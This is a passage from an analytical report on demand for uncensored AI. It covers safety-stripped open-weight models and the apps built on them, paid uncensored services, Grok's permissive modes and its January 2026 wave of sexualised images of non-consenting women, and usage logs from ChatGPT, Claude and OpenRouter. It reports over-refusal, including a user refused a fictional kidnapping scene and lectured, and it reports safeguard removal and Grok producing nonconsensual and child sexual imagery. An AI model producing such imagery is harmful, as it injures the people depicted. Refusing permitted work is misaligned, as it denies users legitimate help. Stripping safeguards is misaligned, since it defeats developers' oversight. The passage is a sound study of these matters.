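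Growth in applications began to accelerate in mid-2025, months before Weidmann's program appeared. 10a Labs searched GitHub for programs that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found that developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase coincided with improvements in Ollama, a free program that downloads and runs a model with one command. About 43 per cent of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions, while only 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. The Dolphin family of uncensored models powers 30 per cent of the applications, mainly because it is available in Ollama by default, according to 10a Labs.

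Developers seem to have lacked an easy way to install models, rather than the models themselves. Someone who wants to build an uncensored chatbot needs one decent model and gains little from having thousands to choose from. Weidmann's program made models easier to create, whereas Ollama made them easier to use. The timing alone can't prove that Ollama caused the rise, because AI coding assistants were making all kinds of programs easier to write in the same period. A comparison with applications built on ordinary open models would help separate the two explanations.

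Even if Ollama caused the rise, the rise fits both views of demand. Easier installation let people act on a weak wish they already had, but it also introduced uncensored chatbots to people who had never thought of wanting one. The gradual pace also fits both views, because installation became easier gradually.

If growth continued long after installation stopped getting easier, that would be better evidence that what people want was changing. Comparing total downloads before and after November 2025 could also help. If people already had all the uncensored models they wanted, quadrupling the supply should leave total downloads roughly the same, but spread over more models.

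The only available figure for downloads since then comes from Weidmann himself. In a Financial Times report, also published by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), he claimed that people had used his program to make more than 3,500 models and had downloaded these 13 million times. That would be about 3,700 downloads per model in roughly six months. Even if he is right, those downloads may have replaced downloads of older uncensored models. The weekly records that Longpre and colleagues analysed could settle the matter, but they end in August 2025.

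There was also a small shock in the opposite direction after 10a Labs collected its data, when the second most prolific copier's account disappeared from Hugging Face. With it went 936 compressed models, or 11 per cent of all the copies in the study. 10a Labs says that copies of these models survive elsewhere, which supports the premise that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it has spread. But without figures for use of the surviving copies, the account's disappearance can't serve as a test of displacement. 10a Labs notes that three accounts made 52 per cent of all the copies. Closing those accounts would make uncensored models harder for many people to run, even though the originals would remain available.

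### What the applications are for

The 1,643 applications that 10a Labs identified give some idea of what developers want from these models. General chatbots make up 37 per cent of them. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs account for 16 per cent each, and the rest include role-play, erotic stories and coding.

10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It considered the rest ambiguous because they could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, but maintained that their developers had also deliberately chosen to do without safety constraints.

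That seems too strong. Ordinary models seldom refuse to summarise a document, and the study includes programs that only recommend an uncensored model. Dolphin comes with Ollama, so some developers probably used it because it was there. Their programs would count towards the uptake of uncensored models, but they wouldn't be evidence that the developers wanted to avoid refusals.

A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had found a much lower rate of malicious use. Two security specialists read through the GitHub projects the team had collected and identified 229 applications that used uncensored models. They judged only 14 (6 per cent) malicious, all of them for erotic role-play or storytelling, and thought most of the others had benign purposes. The gap between 6 and 25 per cent may be explained by the different periods, the different definitions of malice, or the use of people to sort the applications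 in one study and GPT-5 in the other.

The mix of purposes depends heavily on where researchers look.

| What the researchers examined | Share for erotic role-play | Share for hacking or security |
|---|---|---|
| 11,598 models on Hugging Face (Lin and colleagues) | 30% | 4% |
| 52 web applications (Lin and colleagues) | 71% | 19% |
| 229 applications on GitHub (Lin and colleagues) | 5% | None judged malicious |
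| 1,643 applications on GitHub (10a Labs) | 5% | 16% |

Both GitHub studies found little erotic role-play, but it dominates the websites, which anyone can use without installing anything. The most likely reason is that GitHub is a site for programmers. Someone who wants an erotic story can use one of the websites or talk to a downloaded model directly, without publishing any software. The web sample is also skewed toward erotic role-play, because Lin and colleagues took some of it from directories of sexual chatbots.

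Few of the GitHub applications seem to have attracted a following, and most may have almost no users besides their developers. GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, and these applications have about 11,600 stars in total, or about seven each on average. More than a third of the stars belong to applications built on one producer's models.

None of this shows what people type into a model on their own computer, which no one else, including the developer, can normally see. WXXI News reports anecdotes, including posts on X about making pornography, a recommendation on a crime forum for someone planning scam calls, and a pro-ISIS chat room user's claim to have researched explosives with an uncensored AI. These show that harmful demand exists, but not what share of total demand it makes up.

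### What people pay for

Paying for an uncensored model is stronger evidence of wanting one than downloading it out of curiosity. Several companies now sell online access to these models, so customers don't need a powerful computer or technical skill.

Venice.ai is the most developed service 10a Labs found. It offers 144 models, including mainstream ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of Dolphin, and this model reportedly refuses only 2.2 per cent of the requests that other models might decline. Venice charges developers $0.20 per million tokens they send to its main uncensored model, and $0.50 for a version for role-play. A token is a word or part of one, and a million of them fill seven or eight novels. A purchase at these prices shows only that the buyer values the service at a few cents or more.

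Hobbyists have republished the commissioned model 73 times on Hugging Face, where it is free. A customer who rents it from Venice is therefore paying for the convenience of not having to run it, as well as for its lack of refusals. That convenience is worth at least the price to the customer, which again suggests that inconvenience keeps many people from using uncensored models. The number of customers Venice has, and how often they choose an uncensored model over GPT or Claude on the same site, would be much better evidence than its prices.

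Lin and colleagues found that 37 of the 52 web applications they studied charged for use, through subscriptions or credits. One was Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service with over 14,000 active users and subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. On its discussion server, 183 accounts had mentioned paying for membership since September 2023. That is 1.3 per cent of the number of active users, though the researchers treat it as a minimum because most subscribers would have no reason to mention paying. The memberships also include voice calls and access to other models, so subscribers are not paying only for the absence of refusals.

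Abliteration.ai, which Gizmodo describes as a Palo Alto start-up promising AI that "doesn't say no", seeks professional customers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says the company wants to support offensive cyber operations, security teams' test attacks on their own systems, and trials of AI agents. The company's co-founder, Devon, argues that defenders have to be able to reproduce what an attacker would do. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, likens such models to sociopaths and expects people to use them for harm. The company has not yet introduced robust identity checks, so its customers may include people other than the professionals it seeks.

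Some security firms find the service valuable, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves. If its customers are mainly security teams that other assistants refuse to help with legitimate work, their demand resembles that of people who jailbreak models for harmless requests. The company also offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own restrictions, so it evidently expects some of them to want control over what a model refuses rather than a model that never refuses.

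### Weaker models

Someone who replaces a leading assistant with an uncensored model usually gets worse answers. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, which suits a good home graphics card but is small for commercial AI. The answers are worse mostly because of the base model, rather than the changes made to it. In Sokhansanj's tests, only about 3 per cent of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, and earlier research found that removing refusals did little damage to a model's general abilities.

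The International AI Safety Report, cited by WXXI News, estimates that the best open models are less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The Irish Times gives a historical lag of six to twelve months. These estimates don't apply to most home users, because the best open models are generally too large for an ordinary computer. Uncensoring a model adds little further delay. Weidmann says he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

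Uptake of uncensored models is a confounded measure of demand for fewer refusals, because it also depends on the models' quality. A person switches only if avoiding refusals is worth more to them than the effort of switching plus the loss in quality. Suppose a writer would give up five hours to avoid refusals. Setting up an uncensored model takes two hours, and she would give up another four to keep the better prose of her usual assistant. She stays because those six hours outweigh the five, and download counts don't reflect her wish to avoid refusals. In such cases, uptake understates how many people would choose an equally good assistant that never refused.

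Quality seems to matter even to people who seek out an uncensored service. Lin and colleagues found that 71 per cent of the web applications also offered closed models or models with safeguards. Muah.AI includes GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in its more expensive memberships, so some of its keenest customers may be paying extra for models that refuse more requests.

Uptake can also overstate the demand for unrestricted answers. Local models are free and private, and some people choose an uncensored one for those reasons without caring much about refusals. Comparing an uncensored model's uptake with that of its unaltered original would address both this problem and the quality problem, because both versions are free, private and able to run on the same computer. The 38.4 million downloads of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct give some indication of the result, but a proper comparison would match each altered model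 with its original and exclude automated downloads.

Paid services may soon offer a different way to test whether poor quality has been holding demand back. They run models on their own servers, so customers can use models too large for a home computer. In October 2025, only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, was uncensored, according to Sokhansanj. Abliteration.ai has since built its latest product on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released only a month earlier. If quality has been the obstacle, services like this should gain customers quickly as their models approach the quality of the leading assistants, even if they get no easier to use.

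## Grok's permissive modes

Grok removes most of the obstacles to running an uncensored model at home. It runs on xAI's servers, is free to try and comes as part of X. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* (2026), it still lagged behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at the start of 2026, but the loss in quality is presumably much smaller than with a model that fits on a home computer. If effort and poor quality have been holding back demand for fewer refusals, that demand should show up in Grok's figures.

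### From edgy jokes to sexual content

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and contrasted its chatbot with rivals that he called "woke". In *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report for the Washington Post that the company launched Grok with an emphasis on being edgy and occasionally vulgar. At that stage, Grok was permissive mainly in its tone and politics.

In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who trained Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and other disturbing material. The company had earlier told several teams to skip such material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it, but by summer it had reversed that policy. Former employees told Siddiqui and colleagues that Musk was pressing to make Grok more popular and championed a measure called "user active seconds", the time people spend talking to the chatbot.

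Ani, an anime-style companion, came out soon afterwards. The Post obtained its instructions, which told it to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another companion had instructions to leave users "breathless and wanting more right now". Business Insider describes a chatbot that switches between "sexy" and "unhinged" modes. In August 2025 xAI added Spicy Mode to its image and video generator so that verified adult subscribers could make sensual content.

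The instructions are a very clear example of a seller trying to create the want that it serves, as Galbraith described. They are evidence of what xAI intended, but not of how its users were affected. Someone who spends two hours with Ani instead of one may have acquired a new want, or may have found a better outlet for existing loneliness.

### The wave of January 2026

People had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs for months before it became news. One xAI worker told Siddiqui and colleagues that they often saw such requests from spring 2025, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90 per cent of them. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a review for parents, dates the misuse of Grok's public X account to that summer. In December xAI merged its editing tools into X, which let anyone with an account have Grok alter a picture and post the result publicly.

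Gold (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that the trend may have started with adult-content creators who had Grok make sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Other users almost immediately asked Grok for similar pictures of women who had not consented. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, compared Grok's public output before and after that post. The account published 311,762 images in the nine days before it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. The Times used AI models to sort a sample of 525,000 images, checked some by hand, and estimated that at least 41 per cent of the 4.4 million, about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The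 Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65 per cent from a random sample of 20,000, but it also counted images of men and children. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated that Grok had made more than 23,000.

Even then, Grok usually refused to produce nudity but would put real people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. The bikini probably became the standard request partly because it was just within that limit. If so, xAI's rules shaped what people asked for as well as how much of it they got.

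### The limits and their gaps

On 8 January X restricted image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images dropped sharply. Indonesia blocked Grok that weekend, and Malaysia did the same a day later. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X would also block users from generating such images where they are illegal.

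These measures had much less effect on Grok's separate app and website. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make such images of real people in the app after the announcement, and Reuters got the chatbot to produce them in February. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that an investigation in June found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

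Moderation seems to have tightened in the spring, at least for some subscribers, who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over Grok, which SpaceX has owned since Musk merged his companies in February. Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reports that they allege the company used Spicy Mode to "push its lagging product to tens of millions of new users". X's safety team replied that people who make explicit deepfakes deliberately break its terms, and that it keeps adjusting its protections as they change tactics. New Mexico also sued on 1 December and named Musk himself as a defendant, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026).

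### How many people use Grok

*Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that the app-data firm Apptopia estimated daily downloads of the Grok app at about 500,000 in late December and close to 1 million in early January. Another firm, Sensor Tower, found that average daily downloads worldwide were 72 per cent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December. According to Social Media Today, a third firm, AppMagic, counted more than 20 million downloads in January but only 8.3 million in April.

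The number of people using Grok moved in the opposite direction. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026) takes its figures from the document SpaceX published before selling shares to the public.

| Measure | Before the wave | January 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily downloads (Kantrowitz) | About 500,000 | Close to 1 million | Not reported |
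| Monthly downloads (Social Media Today) | Not reported | Over 20 million | 8.3 million in April |
| Share of daily US users of chatbot apps (Kantrowitz) | 12.0% | 15.2% | Not reported |
| Monthly users of Grok features (EconoTimes) | About 89 million at the end of 2025 | Not reported | About 117 million on 31 March |

Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share* (2026) gives a different US share for January, 17.8 per cent, up from 14 per cent in December, and also credits Apptopia. The most likely explanation is that these figures cover only the three largest chatbots. Reuters' shares for ChatGPT (52.9 per cent), Gemini (29.4) and Grok (17.8) add up to about 100. Apptopia's own summary, Blacker's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), gives the same three apps 45.3, 25.2 and 15.2 per cent, which add up to 85.7. Dividing each of these shares by 85.7 per cent reproduces Reuters' figures to within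 0.1 percentage points. The same method also works for Grok in January 2025, when one series has 1.6 per cent and the other 1.9.

Most of Grok's growth came before the wave on either count. On the wider count, its share rose 10.4 points in the eleven months to December, an average of just under one point a month. It rose another 3.2 points in January, about two points more than that average.

### Who pays

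Few people pay for Grok. Recon Analytics surveyed 260,000 Americans and found that 0.174 per cent were paying for Grok in the second quarter of 2026, while more than 6 per cent were paying for ChatGPT, according to Republic World's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Falls Behind as ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Surge Ahead*.

Part of this gap exists because ChatGPT has far more users. Fortune (2026) compared each product's subscribers with its own users, and found that 1.6 per cent of Grok's users paid for a SuperGrok plan, while roughly 5 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025. The Grok figure may be too low, because some of X's paid plans include better access to Grok. Social Media Today reports 4.4 million subscribers to those plans and 1.9 million to SuperGrok. If all of them were paying for Grok, the share would be 5.4 per cent, about the same as ChatGPT's. Many X subscribers presumably pay for other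 reasons, so the true share lies somewhere in between.

A subscription is also weak evidence that someone wants fewer refusals, because subscribers get higher limits and other features too. The problem has grown since August 2026, when SpaceX began testing Grok Bot, an agent that manages email and contacts potential customers. It has no free version, and *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports 800,000 paid weekly users. Paying for help with email is not evidence of demand for Spicy Mode, although both products carry the Grok name.

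Few businesses use Grok. Republic World cites a study by Enterprise Technology Research in which 7 per cent of companies were actively using it. Grok's reputation for explicit images may put off corporate buyers, and if so, permissiveness drives away some customers even as it attracts others. Grok's weaker capabilities could explain the low figure just as well.

### Old demand, new demand or novelty

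The January wave could have come from people who had long wanted such images and finally had an easy way to make them. Publicity could instead have created the desire, or people could have been trying something new.

On the release test, the timing is evidence against the idea that users already wanted these edits and were only waiting for a tool. Grok's account was already editing an average of about 35,000 images of all kinds a day in the days before 31 December. In the nine days from Musk's post, the average was about 490,000. The rules did not loosen on 31 December, so the likely trigger was publicity, both from Musk and from users whose requests and results anyone on X could see.

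The fixed-demand view can explain this. Many people may not have known what Grok could do, and Stigler and Becker treat learning about a product like a fall in its price. Sexual requests were also common early on. Gold reports that AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53 per cent of the images of people showed them in underwear, bikinis or similar clothing. But that sample includes the first two days of the boom, so it can't establish how common sexual requests were before Musk's post.

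X limited the feature after nine days, so nobody can know whether use would have settled at half a million images a day or collapsed as people got bored.

Downloads are the worst available measure for the persistence test because they mostly count people installing the app, who have no reason to install it again while they keep it. News that prompts people to install it in January therefore leaves fewer who might do so in April. AppMagic's April figure comes to about 277,000 downloads a day, compared with the 500,000 that Apptopia estimated for late December. The firms may count differently, but if their figures are comparable, the spike produced no lasting increase in downloads, which fell to roughly half their earlier level. That drop looks like fading novelty, but it could also happen if people kept using the app.

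Use held up better. SpaceX's monthly figure rose by 31 per cent between the end of December and the end of March, by which time the limits had been in force for over two months. Apptopia found that global daily use was 56 per cent higher in the first quarter than in the previous one, but also that Grok loses many of its users. Both figures include people who ask Grok to explain a post or check a fact, so neither measures how many stayed for its permissive modes.

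Image generation also continued on a large scale. In a mid-February meeting reported by Reuters, an xAI executive claimed that the company had generated 6 billion images in the previous 30 days, nearly all of them after the restrictions of 14 January. That is an average of 200 million a day. The public wave at its height was about 0.25 per cent of that rate, so its end would barely have changed the total. Some requests may have produced several versions of an image, which would make the number of requests smaller than 6 billion.

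Much of what remained was sexual. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) relays a June estimate that adult content accounted for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. The Decoder's *Grok AI is reportedly a porn platform now* attributes the estimate to two former employees and says it covers images, videos and role-play chats. The estimate measures traffic, and a minority of users can produce most of it. If ten users in a hundred each make 50 adult pictures a day and the other ninety each ask three questions, adult content is 65 per cent of requests but comes from only a tenth of users.

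Even so, this is the best evidence in Grok's case of a lasting taste for adult content. It doesn't pass the persistence test, because the companions and adult settings might have created some of the demand. xAI also never withdrew them entirely, so their continued use is consistent with both views.

The tighter moderation of spring 2026 came closer to a withdrawal. For *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'*, Novak (2026) obtained 153 of the 873 complaints mentioning Grok held by the Federal Trade Commission. A subscriber in Minnesota said that images and prompts that had worked for weeks no longer did, and called it "a bait and switch". A user in New Jersey, who had been writing fiction with Grok since late December, complained that it now refused to write a kidnapping scene and lectured the user on morality instead.

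Such anger could be reactance, but a customer who has paid for a service and gets less of it has an ordinary reason to complain. Many of the other complaints were about usage limits or cancelling subscriptions. The New Jersey writer, like some jailbreakers, seems to have wanted only a harmless request answered.

### What else was changing

Nate Elliott, an analyst at Emarketer, told Reuters that he suspected cross-promotion with X was the biggest reason for Grok's growth. X puts Grok in its navigation bar and bundles it with subscriptions. X also had unusually heavy traffic in early January, when its head of product announced record engagement, so more people than usual would have come across Grok regardless of what it offered. Apptopia partly disagrees with Elliott. It found that Grok gets some users from X but is mostly building its own audience.

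The wave depended heavily on free access. From 8 to 14 January, only subscribers could ask Grok's account for the images that everyone had been able to request before. According to Kapoor, the restriction was also meant to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. The number of images fell sharply during those days, which suggests that most requesters did not want them enough to pay for a subscription or give up their anonymity. Some may have moved to the app, where nobody could see what they made, but no count of private images from that week is available to check this.

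The bans in Indonesia and Malaysia probably reduced the worldwide downloads that Sensor Tower measured. They can't account for changes in Grok's American share.

Competition affected that share more directly. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) describes the launch of Gemini 3 and the viral success of Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro. Gemini's share rose from 14.7 to 25.2 per cent between January 2025 and January 2026. That gain of 10.5 points was not far behind Grok's 13.6, although Google has much stricter rules on images. An image generator can evidently attract people without producing undressed images of anyone. Rivals' improvements may also have drawn people away from Grok in the spring, when its downloads fell. OpenAI was planning an adult mode for ChatGPT at the time, but had not released it.

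Most of Grok's new users may not have given up a stricter assistant. Blacker reports that about 20 per cent of people who use AI apps use at least two. Someone can keep ChatGPT for work and open Grok for explicit pictures, which shows that they want explicit pictures but not that they generally prefer an assistant that refuses less. The share of men among Grok's users is also weak evidence of what they want from it. Kantrowitz notes that 82 per cent of Grok's weekly users are men, but men also make up 77.8 per cent of users of Claude, which doesn't offer an anime girlfriend.

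### Images of people who did not consent

Users want two quite different kinds of adult content from Grok. The first is explicit stories, chats or pictures of imaginary adults, which involve nobody except the user. Musk has said that Grok's adult setting permits some nudity of this sort in the United States, comparable to an R-rated film. The second is sexual images of a particular person who has not agreed to them.

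The second is a poor measure of what users want from an assistant, partly because the people in the pictures are often users too. Conger and colleagues found that some of the women were public figures and others appeared to be everyday users of X. One wrote "Immediately delete this" under a sexualised picture of herself. A count of uptake includes each image but not her wish that Grok had refused. A fair survey of X's users would include both the people who request these images and the people shown in them, and it would probably find that many who enjoy explicit fiction also want an assistant that won't make sexualised pictures of them for strangers.

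The request also has less to do with the assistant than it seems. In private fiction, the user values the story. During the wave, Grok posted its pictures publicly, where the woman and her followers could see them. Some users presumably wanted an audience or wanted to humiliate the woman, so a picture of an imaginary woman would not have satisfied them. Such a user wants power over another person. Grok was the easiest way to get it that week, but photo-editing software can serve the same purpose with more work.

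The January totals don't measure this wish accurately either. They classify images by how the people in them look, not by whether those people consented. The 1.8 million probably include images of some of the performers who were advertising themselves, and the campaign group's 3 million can include images of Musk and his friends in swimwear. The totals also count images rather than users, so a few thousand obsessive users could have made a large share of them. As with jailbreaks, others may have joined in because it was a game everyone seemed to be playing.

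Even if the desire to make such images were fixed, a developer would learn little from it about how its assistant should handle a romance novel. The estimate that adult content makes up most of Grok's traffic is too broad, since it may mix requests about real people with private fantasy. A more useful figure would be the number of people who use the adult settings each month, excluding all requests that involve a real person. SpaceX could calculate this from its records, and three states now have a reason to ask for those records.

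## ChatGPT: what users ask for, and the adult mode that was shelved

Some people choose Grok because it allows what other assistants refuse, so its figures are weak evidence about everyone else. ChatGPT has a much broader user base, about 700 million people a week by July 2025, and stricter rules on sexual content. If most users want an assistant without limits, some sign of that should appear in what they type into ChatGPT.

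### What the logs contain

The largest study of ChatGPT's records is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team at OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. It sampled one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, sorted each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. "Relationships and personal reflection" made up 1.9 per cent of messages, and "games and role play", which includes requests for an AI girlfriend, made up 0.4 per cent.

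None of the 24 categories is for sexual content. An erotic story would count as fiction, an explicit picture as image creation, and a question about sex perhaps as health advice. The 0.4 per cent therefore doesn't measure sexual use, which could be higher or lower. The model also classified fewer messages as "self-expression", the group that contains small talk, relationships and role-play, than human judges did.

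ChatGPT users sent about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so even 0.4 per cent of messages amounted to roughly 10 million a day.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) covers about 4.5 million conversations from two weeks in April 2025. Anthropic excluded requests for content, such as blog posts or short stories, then used one of its own models to identify "affective" conversations, in which people seek advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play for emotional or psychological reasons. These came to 2.9 per cent of the total. Companionship and all role-play together made up less than 0.5 per cent, and romantic or sexual role-play less than 0.1 per cent. Anthropic says the last figure reflects Claude's training, which discourages such role-play. Its usage policy also bans sexually explicit content.

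Anthropic's criteria for role-play lower the figure further. According to its appendix to the study (2025), sexual role-play had to include detailed descriptions of sexual acts, and Anthropic kept only role-play conversations with at least four messages from the user. Someone who asked once, was refused and left would not be counted. Claude resisted users less than 10 per cent of the time in conversations about advice, coaching, counselling and companionship, but Anthropic left role-play out of that analysis because there was so little of it.

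A newer study, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that users sought guidance on what to do next in roughly 6 per cent of a million conversations. Guidance includes money and careers, so this doesn't mean that emotional use doubled in a year. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that 12 per cent of the guidance conversations were about relationships, which would be about 0.7 per cent of all conversations.

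Role-play is far more common on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of OpenRouter and the venture-capital firm a16z, analysed records covering more than 100 trillion tokens. It found that role-play accounted for about 52 per cent of the tokens that open-weight models processed.

The researchers did not see the text. OpenRouter sorts about 0.25 per cent of prompts by topic, from customers who agree to this in return for a discount. It uses a Google classifier that reads up to the first 1,000 characters of each prompt. The researchers then grouped the topics, and their role-play group contains everything labelled as adult, along with role-playing games and some creative dialogue. The adult label covers 15.4 per cent of the group's tokens, and role-playing games cover nearly 60 per cent. Some of those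 games may turn explicit after the first 1,000 characters.

These figures allow a rough estimate of adult content's share of the whole marketplace. Open-weight models handled about a third of all tokens by late 2025, so their role-play made up about 17 per cent of all tokens. They also handled about 58 per cent of role-play, so role-play on all models made up about 30 per cent of all tokens. If 15.4 per cent of this was adult, adult content made up between 4 and 5 per cent of all tokens. The inputs come from slightly different periods, so the estimate could easily be off by a few percentage points.

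The oldest of these records is WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Wenting Zhao and colleagues, who described it in a 2024 paper, offered free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to have their chats published. Users didn't need an account. The Washington Post analysed the collection in 2024 and classed about 7 per cent of conversations as sexual.

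| Service | Unit | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Chatterji and colleagues) | Messages, one from each conversation | 0.4% games and role-play, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Conversations | Under 0.1% romantic or sexual role-play |
| Open-weight models on OpenRouter (Aubakirova and colleagues) | Tokens | About 52% role-play |
| WildChat (Washington Post) | Conversations | About 7% sexual |

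### Why the shares differ

Counting tokens instead of conversations can account for a very large difference. Chat software usually sends the model the whole conversation again with each new message. Suppose that each message and its reply come to 200 tokens. The first exchange then uses 200 tokens, the second 400, the third 600, and a conversation of n exchanges uses

200 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 100n(n + 1)

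A single question uses 200 tokens, and a role-play of 50 exchanges uses 255,000. If four out of 1,000 conversations are role-plays of that length and the rest are single questions, role-play makes up 0.4 per cent of the conversations, 17 per cent of the messages and 84 per cent of the tokens.

Chatterji and colleagues report shares of messages, but they chose conversations at random and took one message from each. They weighted the results to match the total number of messages sent each day, which doesn't correct for conversation length. In the invented case, their method would give 0.4 per cent rather than 17 per cent. If role-players have unusually long conversations, role-play makes up a larger share of ChatGPT messages than the published figure.

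But long conversations can't fully explain OpenRouter's figure. Programmers there often send prompts of more than 20,000 tokens, so counting tokens inflates programming's share too, and role-play still came close to it in volume.

The services also have different users. ChatGPT's are close to a cross-section of chatbot users. OpenRouter's customers include many developers, and a company that runs a role-play app can send all its users' traffic through a single account. WildChat attracted people who wanted free access to OpenAI's models and didn't mind strangers reading their conversations. Marc Zao-Sanders's ranking of AI uses in the Harvard Business Review put therapy and companionship first. Chatterji and colleagues think his sample was unrepresentative because he gathered examples from Reddit, Quora and online articles.

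What a service permits also seems to affect what people use it for. OpenRouter's customers can switch between models without installing anything, and they use different models for different tasks. Programming and technology make up more than 80 per cent of Claude's use there, and role-play very little. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often make up more than two-thirds of the use of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Between May and the autumn of 2025, the share of role-play tokens going to closed models fell from about 70 to 42 per cent. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models appeal to role-players partly because they often have fewer content filters.

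They did not measure refusals, though, and price may explain as much as refusals do. They describe role-play as a high-volume use with low costs, where open-weight models have an advantage. Most of these people were not using uncensored models either, since Sokhansanj found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter that October. Despite xAI's adult settings, programming often accounted for more than 80 per cent of the use of its Grok models on OpenRouter for most of 2025. Role-play became more noticeable in late November, when some consumer apps were offering an xAI model free.

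### Requests that nobody makes

All these logs record what people asked for, and people tend not to ask for what they expect an assistant to refuse. Let w be the share of conversations in which the user would like sexual content if it were available. Let a be the share of those in which the user actually asks, and r the share of such requests that end up in the researchers' count. The share that researchers report is then

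s = w × a × r

The researchers would get a result of 0.1 per cent if w were 0.1 per cent and everybody asked, but also if w were 10 per cent, one person in fifty asked, and they counted half of the requests.

Several choices in the ChatGPT study probably reduce r. The researchers left out deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. They had good reasons, mostly to do with privacy, but people are presumably more likely to delete a conversation, or to have it without logging in, if it is sexual.

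Refusals reduce how often users ask. A user has a reason to ask when p × v is greater than k, where p is the chance they expect of getting an answer, v is the value of the answer to them, and k is the downside of asking, including embarrassment and any worry about losing the account. Suppose a user would give up ten minutes to get the answer and one minute to avoid having to ask. If they start by putting the chance at one in two and halve it after each refusal, they will stop after three refusals, because the expected value of a fourth attempt is only about 38 seconds. Their later logs will contain no sexual requests, even though they value the answer as much as before. Someone who has heard from friends that ChatGPT always refuses may never ask.

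A developer that judges demand by its logs can therefore underestimate it. As the developer refuses more requests, users make fewer of them, and it sees less reason to change the rule. An early norm can last this way even if what users want stays the same, so its persistence is not good evidence that demand is malleable.

A low share of requests for sexual content has at least four possible explanations. Perhaps few people want it from an assistant. Others may want it but go without, or get it from another service. Some may have stopped wanting it because they couldn't get it.

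Low demand for erotica is plausible for much of the public. Nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations are about practical guidance, finding information or writing, and these requests aren't substitutes for erotica. Even the WildChat users, who didn't risk losing an account, mostly asked about non-sexual topics. But they were using OpenAI's models, which refused many sexual requests, so the 7 per cent figure may also understate demand.

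When one kind of ChatGPT use declines, users may have moved to other products rather than lost interest. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12 per cent of messages to around 5 per cent in the year to July 2025. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that this may be because so much AI programming now happens in code editors and automated agents instead. Role-players may have left in the same way for companion apps, Grok or open-weight models, and the way users sort themselves between models on OpenRouter suggests that at least some of them did.

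Adaptation is the hardest of the four to detect, because a person who has stopped wanting something looks the same in the logs as one who never wanted it. Some evidence suggests that use can create requests. Anthropic found that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship, although the person hadn't come for that. On ChatGPT, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year, mainly because existing users changed what they asked for. The researchers think people's use is growing partly because they are slowly discovering what ChatGPT can do. That would fit Stigler and Becker's account as well as it would fit a change in wants.

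OpenAI could learn more by comparing what people request in their first week on ChatGPT with what they request in later months. If sexual requests were common at first and then declined mainly among people ChatGPT had refused, this would suggest that users learn not to ask. OpenAI would still have to ask those users whether they had found the content elsewhere, gone without it or lost interest.

### The adult mode

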